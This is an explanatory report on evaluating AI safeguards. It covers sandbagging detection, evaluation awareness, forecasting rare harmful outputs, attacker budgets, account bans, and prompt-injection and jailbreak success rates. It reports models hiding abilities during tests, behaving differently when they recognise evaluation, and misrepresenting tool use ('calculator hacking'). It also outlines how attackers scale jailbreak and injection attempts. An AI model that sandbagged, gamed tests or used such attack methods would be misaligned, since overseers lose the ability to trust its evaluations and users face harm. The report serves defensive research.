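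Noise gave weak results. After the game, AISI found an average improvement ratio of 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they weren't, compared with about 2 for models that were simply told to underperform. Probes, small classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better. They correctly pointed to Cedar in the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a paper on finding hidden abilities by altering parts of the model, cites newer evidence that probes behave differently from model to model and perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

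The main game had only two sandbagging models, both made from Llama 3.3 70B, and one blue team, so AISI can't say how often each method would work in general. Its advice still seems sound. A developer who only needs to know what a model can do should train it on correct examples of the test, which removes sandbagging whether or not anyone detects it.

That advice doesn't help with tasks for which nobody has correct examples. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that in tasks such as security review, a person or a weaker model usually judges the work without an answer key. Repeated sampling could still help if a reviewer can confirm each finding separately. If the model mentions a serious security hole in only one of 100 reports and the hole turns out to be real, the model was able to find it. This doesn't show that the model was hiding its ability, because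 an honest model might also notice the hole only once in 100 attempts.

### Models that recognise a test

To hide its abilities only during tests, a model must recognize when it is being tested, so developers now measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness. In a simulation, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's work. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests, the rate for Astra was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

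Anthropic's figures come from tools that read a model's internal activity. The forum writer cheema (2026) quotes them in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model treated the situation as a test and this appeared to influence something it did. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. Anthropic's figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's or Apollo's, which count only what a model writes in its reasoning.

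None of these numbers shows that a model was sandbagging. OpenAI studies a broader category, metagaming, which covers any reasoning about graders or oversight, and notes that metagaming is not harmful in itself. A model might recognise a test and still behave as usual. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often awareness of being tested influenced a choice without estimating how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

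In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was about 57% when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned being in a test, so Astra's better record didn't depend on tasks where it mentioned this. The comparison can't account for awareness that a model doesn't write down. Apollo was more cautious about its own tests, concluding that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common, and models' covert abilities stronger, than the company believes.

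For repeated sampling, how often a model recognises tests on average matters less than how that rate varies between tasks. Suppose a model recognises a test on half of all attempts and holds back whenever it does. If recognition is random, the model has about a 0.1% chance of holding back on every one of ten attempts at a task, so the evaluator will almost certainly see some real effort. But if the model always recognises half the tasks as tests and never recognises the rest, resampling will never reveal the ability it hides on the first half. The average is 50% in both cases, but developers could distinguish them by publishing the rate for each task. They could then rewrite the tasks that the model always recognises.

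## How can a developer forecast rare failures across all users?

Even a test that models can't recognise may be too small to reveal the failures that matter. Safety tests usually have hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models receive billions a day from users. If one query in a million gets a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries will miss the problem 99.9% of the time, but a billion queries will produce about 1,000 harmful answers.

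The attack success rate gives the share of requests that an attacker can break in k attempts. A developer with millions of users also needs to know whether any query will get a harmful answer, which depends on the queries that are easiest to break rather than the hardest.

### Hard tail and easy tail

The attack success rate at large k depends on the hard tail, but when millions of different queries get one answer each, the most dangerous queries are in the easy tail, where the chance of a harmful answer (p) is highest.

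Suppose p is never above one in a million across a large collection of queries and averages a third of that, and the hard tail has an exponent b of 0.5. Now suppose one query in every 100,000 is replaced with one that gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. The attack success rate changes by at most 0.001 percentage points at any k, but the chance of at least one harmful answer among a million queries rises from 28% to over 99.9%. The exponent is still 0.5, so knowing it exactly would not have helped the developer see this increase.

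The last two figures come from a simple formula. If N queries are independent draws from the same collection and each gets one answer, then

chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − average p)^N

Only the average matters, but a few queries can account for most of it. Here the replacements raise the average 28-fold, and a test of 1,000 queries would have only a 1% chance of including any of them.

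### Extending the easy tail

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast the easy tail from a test in which nothing went wrong. The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the same p as before, which is the chance that a single answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. It uses the differences in p between queries that have never produced a harmful answer. One such query might have a p of one in 10,000 and another a p of one in 100 million.

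They forecast three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest p among N queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with a p above some threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of N queries gets one answer.

All three depend on how the highest values of p grow as the number of queries increases. To estimate this, Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score:

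score = −log(−log p)

The score is about −2.9 for a p of one in 100 million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%. They then rank the test queries. With 1,000 of them, the highest score stands for the level that about one query in 1,000 exceeds, the second highest for the level that two in 1,000 exceed, and so on. Through the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line:

log(share of queries scoring above s) = u − v·s

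The constants u and v come from the fit. To forecast the worst of N queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in N exceeds, then convert that score back to a probability. Written in terms of p, the line is a power law:

−log(worst p) = e^(−u/v) · N^(−1/v)

This looks like the earlier formula for attack success, −log(success) = a·k^(−b). But N counts different queries instead of repeated attempts, and the left-hand side describes one query instead of an average over all queries. The exponent 1/v can't be calculated from b.

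The straight line is an assumption from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores.

Suppose a developer measures p for 1,000 queries. The highest value is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in 100 million, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The score rises from −2.91 at the level that one query in 100 exceeds to −2.22 at the level that one in 1,000 exceeds, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.69 to the score. Adding 0.69 halves −log p, which is the same as taking the square root of p.

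| Number of queries (N) | Forecast p of the worst query | Forecast aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 5.6% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | 99.7% |

Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would have given the developer about a 0.01% chance of seeing a harmful answer. With 100,000 queries, the aggregate risk is much higher than the worst query's p because many slightly less risky queries add to it. The line also puts the behaviour frequency, the share of queries with a p above 50%, at about one in 5.4 million.

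### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information across 19 topics. They generated 100,000 queries on each topic using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that its developer had trained to be helpful without refusing. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

Measuring a probability of one in 100 million by sampling would take hundreds of millions of answers. In most of the experiments, the team instead calculated the probability that the model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They used these probabilities for 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

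For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution. This amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores, so its forecasts depend mainly on ordinary queries. The errors below are in base-10 logarithms, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Result | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query: average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst query: forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
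| Behaviour frequency: average error from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk: average error from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line was clearly better and underestimated the risk less often. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

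One fixed sentence is also a poor measure of harm, since a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In some cases, no test query had a p above 50% but a deployment query did. The team correctly forecast this in 75% of those cases.

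The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), then used them while asking the same model two-option questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal.

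### Are ten points enough?

A line fitted to only ten scores is noisy. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) works out where the errors come from. One source is chance in which queries are in the test. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but its true rarity varies from test to test and, averaged on a log scale, is about one in 1,800. High scores therefore look more common than they are, which tends to make the forecast too high. This may partly explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' worst-query forecasts were too low.

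The forecast can also be too high or too low if the true tail bends away from the line, and ten points are too few to detect the bend. Zhou (2026) shows in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that even 100 points can mislead. Zhou scored the toxicity of models' answers and estimated the tail index, which describes how slowly the tail thins out. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, the estimate used the 100 most extreme, and adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28. The pilot had passed a standard test of fit, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

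Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index between two models takes about 1,570 extreme points for each. Jones and colleagues need far fewer because they don't estimate the index. They fit a straight line, which assumes that the index is zero. Zhou's results give this assumption some support, since the index was close to zero for four open models after correcting for the toxicity score's upper limit. But by the formula Zhou uses, an estimate from ten points would have a standard error of about 0.3, so the ten points can't confirm the assumption.

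The most serious error arises when the test lacks a whole kind of query. If one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works well on the model, a test of 1,000 queries will probably contain no example of it, while 100,000 queries will contain about ten. The ten highest test scores then come from the tail of the ordinary queries, so the line fitted to them doesn't account for the trick. Measuring the same 1,000 queries more precisely wouldn't correct this error.

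Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts on real data were too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and defined p as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

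The WildChat result probably differs from Jones and colleagues' results because the queries were different. Jones and colleagues' queries came from one model following one set of instructions for each topic, so a few hundred were likely to include most of the kinds that appeared later. Real users are more varied, so the WildChat result is the better guide to what a developer should expect.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its rare failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a simulated deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But a model that fails often is also easy to forecast, so this training could make failures more common. In an early version, it improved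 the forecast but raised the highest chance of a leak from 11% to over 50%. They fixed this by blocking the part of each update that would raise a query's risk. The language models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is not yet clear whether developers could do this with their largest models.

### When the queries change

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model, but they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt and that users may find new uses for it. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of one such change in the password game. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attack and deployment contained the other kinds, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled.

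Small changes in wording can change p greatly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective, and p often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimate rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

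An attacker who tries many wordings and keeps the ones that work deliberately picks queries from the easy tail. A forecast based on ordinary users' queries therefore doesn't put an upper limit on that attacker's success. A developer could make a separate forecast using queries from a known attack, but it would cover only that attack. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the highest p seen so far as a warning of how close the model is to failing. This would let the developer update the forecast as the queries change.

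### Measuring probabilities too small to sample

The forecast also needs accurate values of p for the riskiest test queries. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that n plain samples can't give an accurate estimate when p is far below 1/n.

Angell and colleagues get around this with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change:

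estimate of p = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the original model / probability under the altered model]

Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000. Each time the altered model gives that answer, count it as 0.0001 of a success. The estimate is correct on average, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer the original can.

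With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate values of p around one in 10,000. The estimates matched those from plain sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times as many samples. The method requires the model's weights, which a developer has. It replaces Jones and colleagues' fixed sentence with a judge that can recognise any harmful answer, but the judge's mistakes affect the result.

Angell and colleagues then used one part of their rewritten requests to forecast the worst query in the other part, and the forecasts were close. The test was easy, though, because the part they predicted was only 2.3 times as large as the part they measured, and their random split put versions of the same request in both parts.

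Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also estimate the chance of rare answers in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using such estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) looks for rare inputs instead, by sampling more heavily where a model tends to fail and then correcting for the oversampling. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

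*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into stages, much as the milestone method does for long tasks, and works on models whose weights are secret. If one query in ten passes a mild threshold, and one in ten of those passes a stricter one, the probability of passing four such stages is one in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce extremely long answers. But their prompts came from a random procedure for choosing tokens, and they warn that the results don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

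### Forecasts in release decisions

Anthropic, where most of Jones's co-authors worked, published a summary of the method. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes it as a way for developers to act before deployment but names no release that depended on it. OpenAI has gone further in applying forecasts, though its method is simpler and doesn't extrapolate to failures rarer than those observed. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has used the results to inform "mitigations and deployment decisions". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also includes estimates of how often the model produces disallowed content on traffic like that of real users.

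To forecast how often a new model will misbehave, OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automatic graders then count each kind of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared these forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts on the same categories.

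The simulation did less well against a very simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in only 11 of the 20 categories, though it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

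Sample size limits how rare a failure the method can measure. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Even if a simulation of that size found no failures, the true rate could be as high as three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

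Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of the simulation could oversample conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. This would let the simulation cover rarer failures without relying on straight-line extrapolation. It would still miss failures that arise only when users do something new with the model, because the old conversations contain no examples of them.

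## How many queries should a defender assume an attacker has?

An ordinary user may rephrase a refused question once or twice, but an attacker can keep trying until they run out of money, time or accounts, or until the developer fixes the weakness. To decide how many attempts to plan for, the developer has to work out which of these limits the attacker will reach first.

### Four kinds of budget

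Attempts on a chat model are cheap. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. An attempt with 500 tokens of each would cost 3 cents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice attacker as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. At 3 cents per attempt, $30,000 would pay for a million attempts.

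Most attackers will have tighter limits. Suppose an attacker has $1,000, 30 days and five accounts, and needs answers to 20 different harmful requests. The developer allows each account 1,000 attempts per day.

| Budget | Calculation | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Per account | 1,000 a day for 30 days | 30,000 |
| Per attacker, by time | Five accounts | 150,000 |
| Per attacker, by money | $1,000 at 3 cents each | about 33,000 |
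| Per request | 33,000 attempts across 20 requests | about 1,700 |
| All attackers | 100 people with $1,000 each | about 3.3 million |

Only the budget per request, 1,700, can serve as the k in ASR@k. The attacker runs out of money long before running out of time, so halving the rate limit would make no difference. Attempts by agents cost far more. Thesis9 estimated that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack on a simulated network cost $50 per run, and at that price $1,000 would pay for only 20 attempts.

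The total number of queries across all attackers matters because one person's discovery can help the rest. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so whoever finds one can share it with people who could never have found it themselves. If each of 1,000 attackers independently has a 0.1% chance of finding one, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

### Working backwards from a success rate

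Feng and colleagues' SABER formula predicts the attack success rate for a given number of attempts. Solving it for k gives the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a target:

k = n · [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − target)]^(1/b)

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts, and the developer wants to know how many attempts it would take to reach 95%. The share of requests still unbroken would have to fall from 40% to 5%, a factor of eight. If that share is proportional to k^(−b) after k attempts, the attack would need 100 · 8^(1/b) attempts.

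| Exponent (b) | Attempts per request | Cost at 3 cents each | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6,400 | $190 | 6 days |
| 0.4 | about 18,000 | $540 | 18 days |
| 0.3 | about 102,000 | $3,100 | 102 days |
| 0.2 | about 3.3 million | $98,000 | 9 years |

A small exponent means that the attacker needs more attempts, because the share of requests that still fail falls slowly as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues give the correct formula but describe it backwards in the accompanying text, where they write that a small exponent makes risk grow quickly and the required budget modest.

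Small errors in b cause large errors in k. If b is between 0.35 and 0.45, k is between 10,000 and 38,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues checked three predictions for a 95% target, each based on 200 attempts per request. The formula predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the attacks needed 484, 320 and 223. These are good results, but the longest forecast covered less than a 2.5-fold increase in attempts, compared with 181-fold in the example with b = 0.4.

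Better refusals raise these numbers in proportion. If training cuts every request's chance of success per attempt (p) to a tenth of its previous value, and p was already small, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. In the row for b = 0.4, that would raise the cost per request from $540 to $5,400, which a determined novice could still afford. Besides making attempts fail more often, the developer can therefore make each failure cost the attacker more than 3 cents.

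### What account bans change

Suppose each failed attempt leads the developer to ban the account with probability d. Each account then ends with either a success or a ban, and the earlier formula for an attack that any failure might end gives the chance of a success:

p / (p + (1 − p) · d) = p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 0.1% and d = 1%, each account has a 9% chance of success, so an attacker needs 32 accounts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

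| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Chance of a ban per failure (d) | Success per account | Accounts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 32 |
| 0.05% | 1% | 4.8% | 62 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.8% | 62 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 301 |

Account controls can matter as much as refusal rates, because doubling the chance of a ban protects the model about as well as halving the chance of a harmful answer. A developer who has already made refusals very reliable may find it easier to go from catching 1% of failed attempts to catching 2% than to halve the chance of a harmful answer again.

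Bans don't change how many attempts the attacker needs. With p = 0.1%, a 95% chance of success takes about 3,000 attempts, whether they come from one account or 32. Bans make the attacker pay for new accounts:

average cost of the first success = [cost of an attempt + (1 − p) · d · cost of a new account] / p

At 3 cents per attempt, the first success costs $30 on average without bans. With d = 1%, the attacker loses about ten accounts before succeeding. If each replacement costs $20 and takes two days to set up, the average cost rises to $230 and the bans add 20 days. If new accounts are free and instant, the bans add almost no cost or delay.

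Identity checks make bans effective because they limit how many accounts one person can have. In this example, an attacker limited to three accounts has a 25% chance of success and can expect to make about 300 failed attempts before losing all three. The same attacker could make a million attempts if money were the only limit.

A rate limit by itself only slows an attacker down. At 100 attempts a day, an attacker with one account needs a month to make 3,000 attempts. The delay helps if the developer is looking for the weakness and can fix it before the attacker finds it.

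A developer may also notice a harmful answer after the model has given it. This is too late if the attacker needed only one answer, but banning the attacker can still disrupt a project that needs dozens.

### Honest users

Stricter bans also affect honest users. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are attackers, and its system bans 99% of attackers and 0.1% of honest users. It will ban 990 attackers and about 10,000 honest users, so 91% of the people it bans are honest.

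Requiring several flags before a ban greatly reduces the number of honest users banned by mistake. Suppose the system wrongly flags 0.1% of honest messages. If one flag is enough for a ban, 9.5% of honest users who send 100 messages will lose their accounts. If a ban takes three flags, only about 0.015% will. However, each attacker also lasts longer. If an attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1% and a failed attempt has a 1% chance of raising a flag, requiring three flags instead of one raises the attacker's chance of success per account from 9% to 25%.

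That comparison assumes that false flags are spread randomly among honest users, but they probably affect mostly people whose work resembles an attack. Anthropic says the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 still block some harmless or borderline cybersecurity work, because it chose a wide safety margin for a more capable model. If each blocked request counted towards a ban, security researchers would reach three flags far more often than other users.

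Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical system in which the developer first suspends a suspicious account temporarily, then warns the user, and bans the account only if the requests continue. In this system, a person reviews the worst cases before the developer reports anyone to the authorities. Anthropic offers vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions. Vetting lets a developer be strict with unknown accounts without shutting out known researchers, though it does little for a student or hobbyist who can't get approval.

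### Models with downloadable weights

None of these limits applies to a model that people can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't see the attempts, cap them or ban anyone. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people can cheaply remove the refusals trained into the model and switch off any separate monitoring model. The developer also can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

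Once a model's weights are released, only computing power limits how many attempts an attacker can make. The attacker can also change the model, so the chance that a single attempt succeeds (p) may be far higher than in any test of the original. A developer who plans to release weights should assume that refusals offer no lasting protection, and should base the decision on what the model can do without them. AISI reports early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can stop a model from learning harmful skills, but says nobody yet knows how precise or effective this is.

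### Attempt counts in published tests

Anthropic has published attack success rates for several numbers of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping that an AI agent will read and obey them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security company Gray Swan for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. VentureBeat gives results for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, from the February 2026 system card. The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card and are for the model with extended thinking and without extra safeguards.

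| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong prompt injections | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no extra safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect prompt injection | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing | 10 | 11 of 129 scenarios |

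The rows don't form a trend because the tests used different attacks and tasks, but progress within the coding test was large. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 23 of its 40 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model, and in 13 against Opus 5. A safeguard that inspects incoming text for hidden instructions reduced the Opus 5 figure to four.

The results for Opus 4.5 show that success rates over a few attempts are a poor guide to success at large budgets. A developer could estimate b from the success rates at 10 and 100 attempts, then calculate how many attempts the attack would need to reach 95%. The 2024 formula, which uses −log(success), gives about 36,000, while SABER's version, which uses the unbroken share, gives about 265,000. The two formulas agree once success is close to 100%, but they still differ widely at 63%.

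Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success, which is more informative than either number alone. On coding, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each would have broken about 27 of them instead of 13. In a similar test of computer use, with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. Every success came from one scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time.

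With 14 scenarios, each one changes the result by about seven percentage points. The Opus 4.6 figure of 78.6% equals 11 out of 14, so it probably comes from a test of the same size. Extra safeguards lowered it to 57.1%, or eight out of 14, a difference of only three scenarios.

Anthropic calls its assumptions, including the budget of 200 attempts, deliberately permissive because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and try each one many times. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is good when the attacker wants to break into one particular company, whose staff might notice 200 suspicious emails.

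It is much weaker when the attacker will accept any victim. According to the same system card, one set of instructions on a public web page can affect every agent that reads it. The attacker needs no account with the AI developer and doesn't pay for the attempts, so bans and prices don't limit them. If 10,000 agents read the page, the attacker gets 10,000 attempts. At the 0.2% rate in the table, about 20 of the agents would obey, if the agents and the attack were typical of the benchmark.

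The browsing test allows ten attempts per scenario, which is low for either kind of attacker. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, which puts the average success rate across scenarios below about 0.23%. But ten failures in any one scenario can't rule out a success rate as high as 26% in that scenario.

### Tests by human experts

Recent tests of attacks on a model's refusals count requests and hours of expert work. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the model, sees when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point and try something else. Because these calls build on one another, they amount to one long attack rather than 400 independent attempts. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

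Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers found no universal jailbreak and got no complete, working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got one with help from a second, less capable model, though Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own. A second company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

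At 3 cents each, 6,500 requests would cost about $200, so the limit on this kind of test is the experts' time. A novice with $30,000 could send 150 times as many requests, but probably couldn't match 74 hours of skilled work. A budget of 6,500 requests is reasonable for a lone expert working for two weeks, but low for all the people who will attack the model after its release combined.

Earlier events with Fable 5 show how much that difference matters. SC Media reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing before the model's release produced a handful of successful jailbreaks. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, researchers at Amazon later found a way past the safeguards, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic temporarily suspended the model. The users of a service with 10 million users would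 match 1,000 hours of testing if one in 10,000 of them spent an hour looking for a jailbreak.

Anthropic brought the model back with a new filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the weakness. How much this protects the model depends on whether each attempt has its own small chance of getting through or the filter always blocks the same prompts, in which case resending a blocked prompt doesn't help.

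A developer can use some of the public's effort for defence by keeping an open invitation to outside researchers. Anthropic now asks researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. One of its four criteria is how easily an attacker could discover the jailbreak, which depends on how many attempts it takes. The others are how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works on, and how easily someone could turn it into a real attack. A jailbreak that takes 100,000 attempts to find could therefore still be serious, since it might work on every kind of task and become public the next day.

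### How long does a jailbreak take?

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 report compares two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak the second.

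For this measure, the experts work without a fixed budget until they succeed, and so far they have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. A developer can compare the effort they needed with the effort an attacker might be willing to make. The measure also reflects what the experts learn from failed attempts.

If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, a universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to develop still costs only $1,400, and the cost per harmful answer falls with each answer the attacker gets from it. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. But the 10-minute result came from a weakness that was already public, so a novice who knew about it could have used it without developing anything.

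The 40-fold improvement is also specific to those two models and that subject. AISI found that other recent models were vulnerable to simple, widely known attacks, and that the same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. Differences in ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and AISI attributes most of the rest to how much effort developers put into their defences. A developer can't assume that next year's model will take 40 times longer to break.

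### A safety case based on time

A safety case for a capable model has to show that the model's safeguards will withstand the attackers it is likely to face. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this a control safety case, as opposed to an inability safety case, which depends on the model being unable to help an attacker even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues work out an example of a control safety case in which they measure the attacker's budget in time.

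In one example, a developer pays a red team to attack its model by trying to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. The result for each tester is a curve of requests answered against hours spent.

Bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer measures the delay from bans separately. During the main test, testers learn when they would have lost an account, and the developer adds a penalty to their time. A second team estimates how long the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

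The next step is to work out how the extra time affects an attacker's chance of causing harm. Suppose an attacker needs r answers and could use Q of them per day if there were no safeguards. Without safeguards, this takes r/Q days. With them, it takes an additional E(r) days, so

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

For example, an attacker who needs 100 answers and can use five a day would finish in 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the project takes 80. If 60% of attackers would keep going for 20 days but only 10% for 80, the safeguards cut the number who finish to a sixth, even though anyone who keeps going for 80 days still succeeds.

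The yearly risk follows from combining these quantities:

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempted attacks per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to continue. Unlike elsewhere, an "attempt" here is a whole project lasting more than two weeks, which may include thousands of queries.

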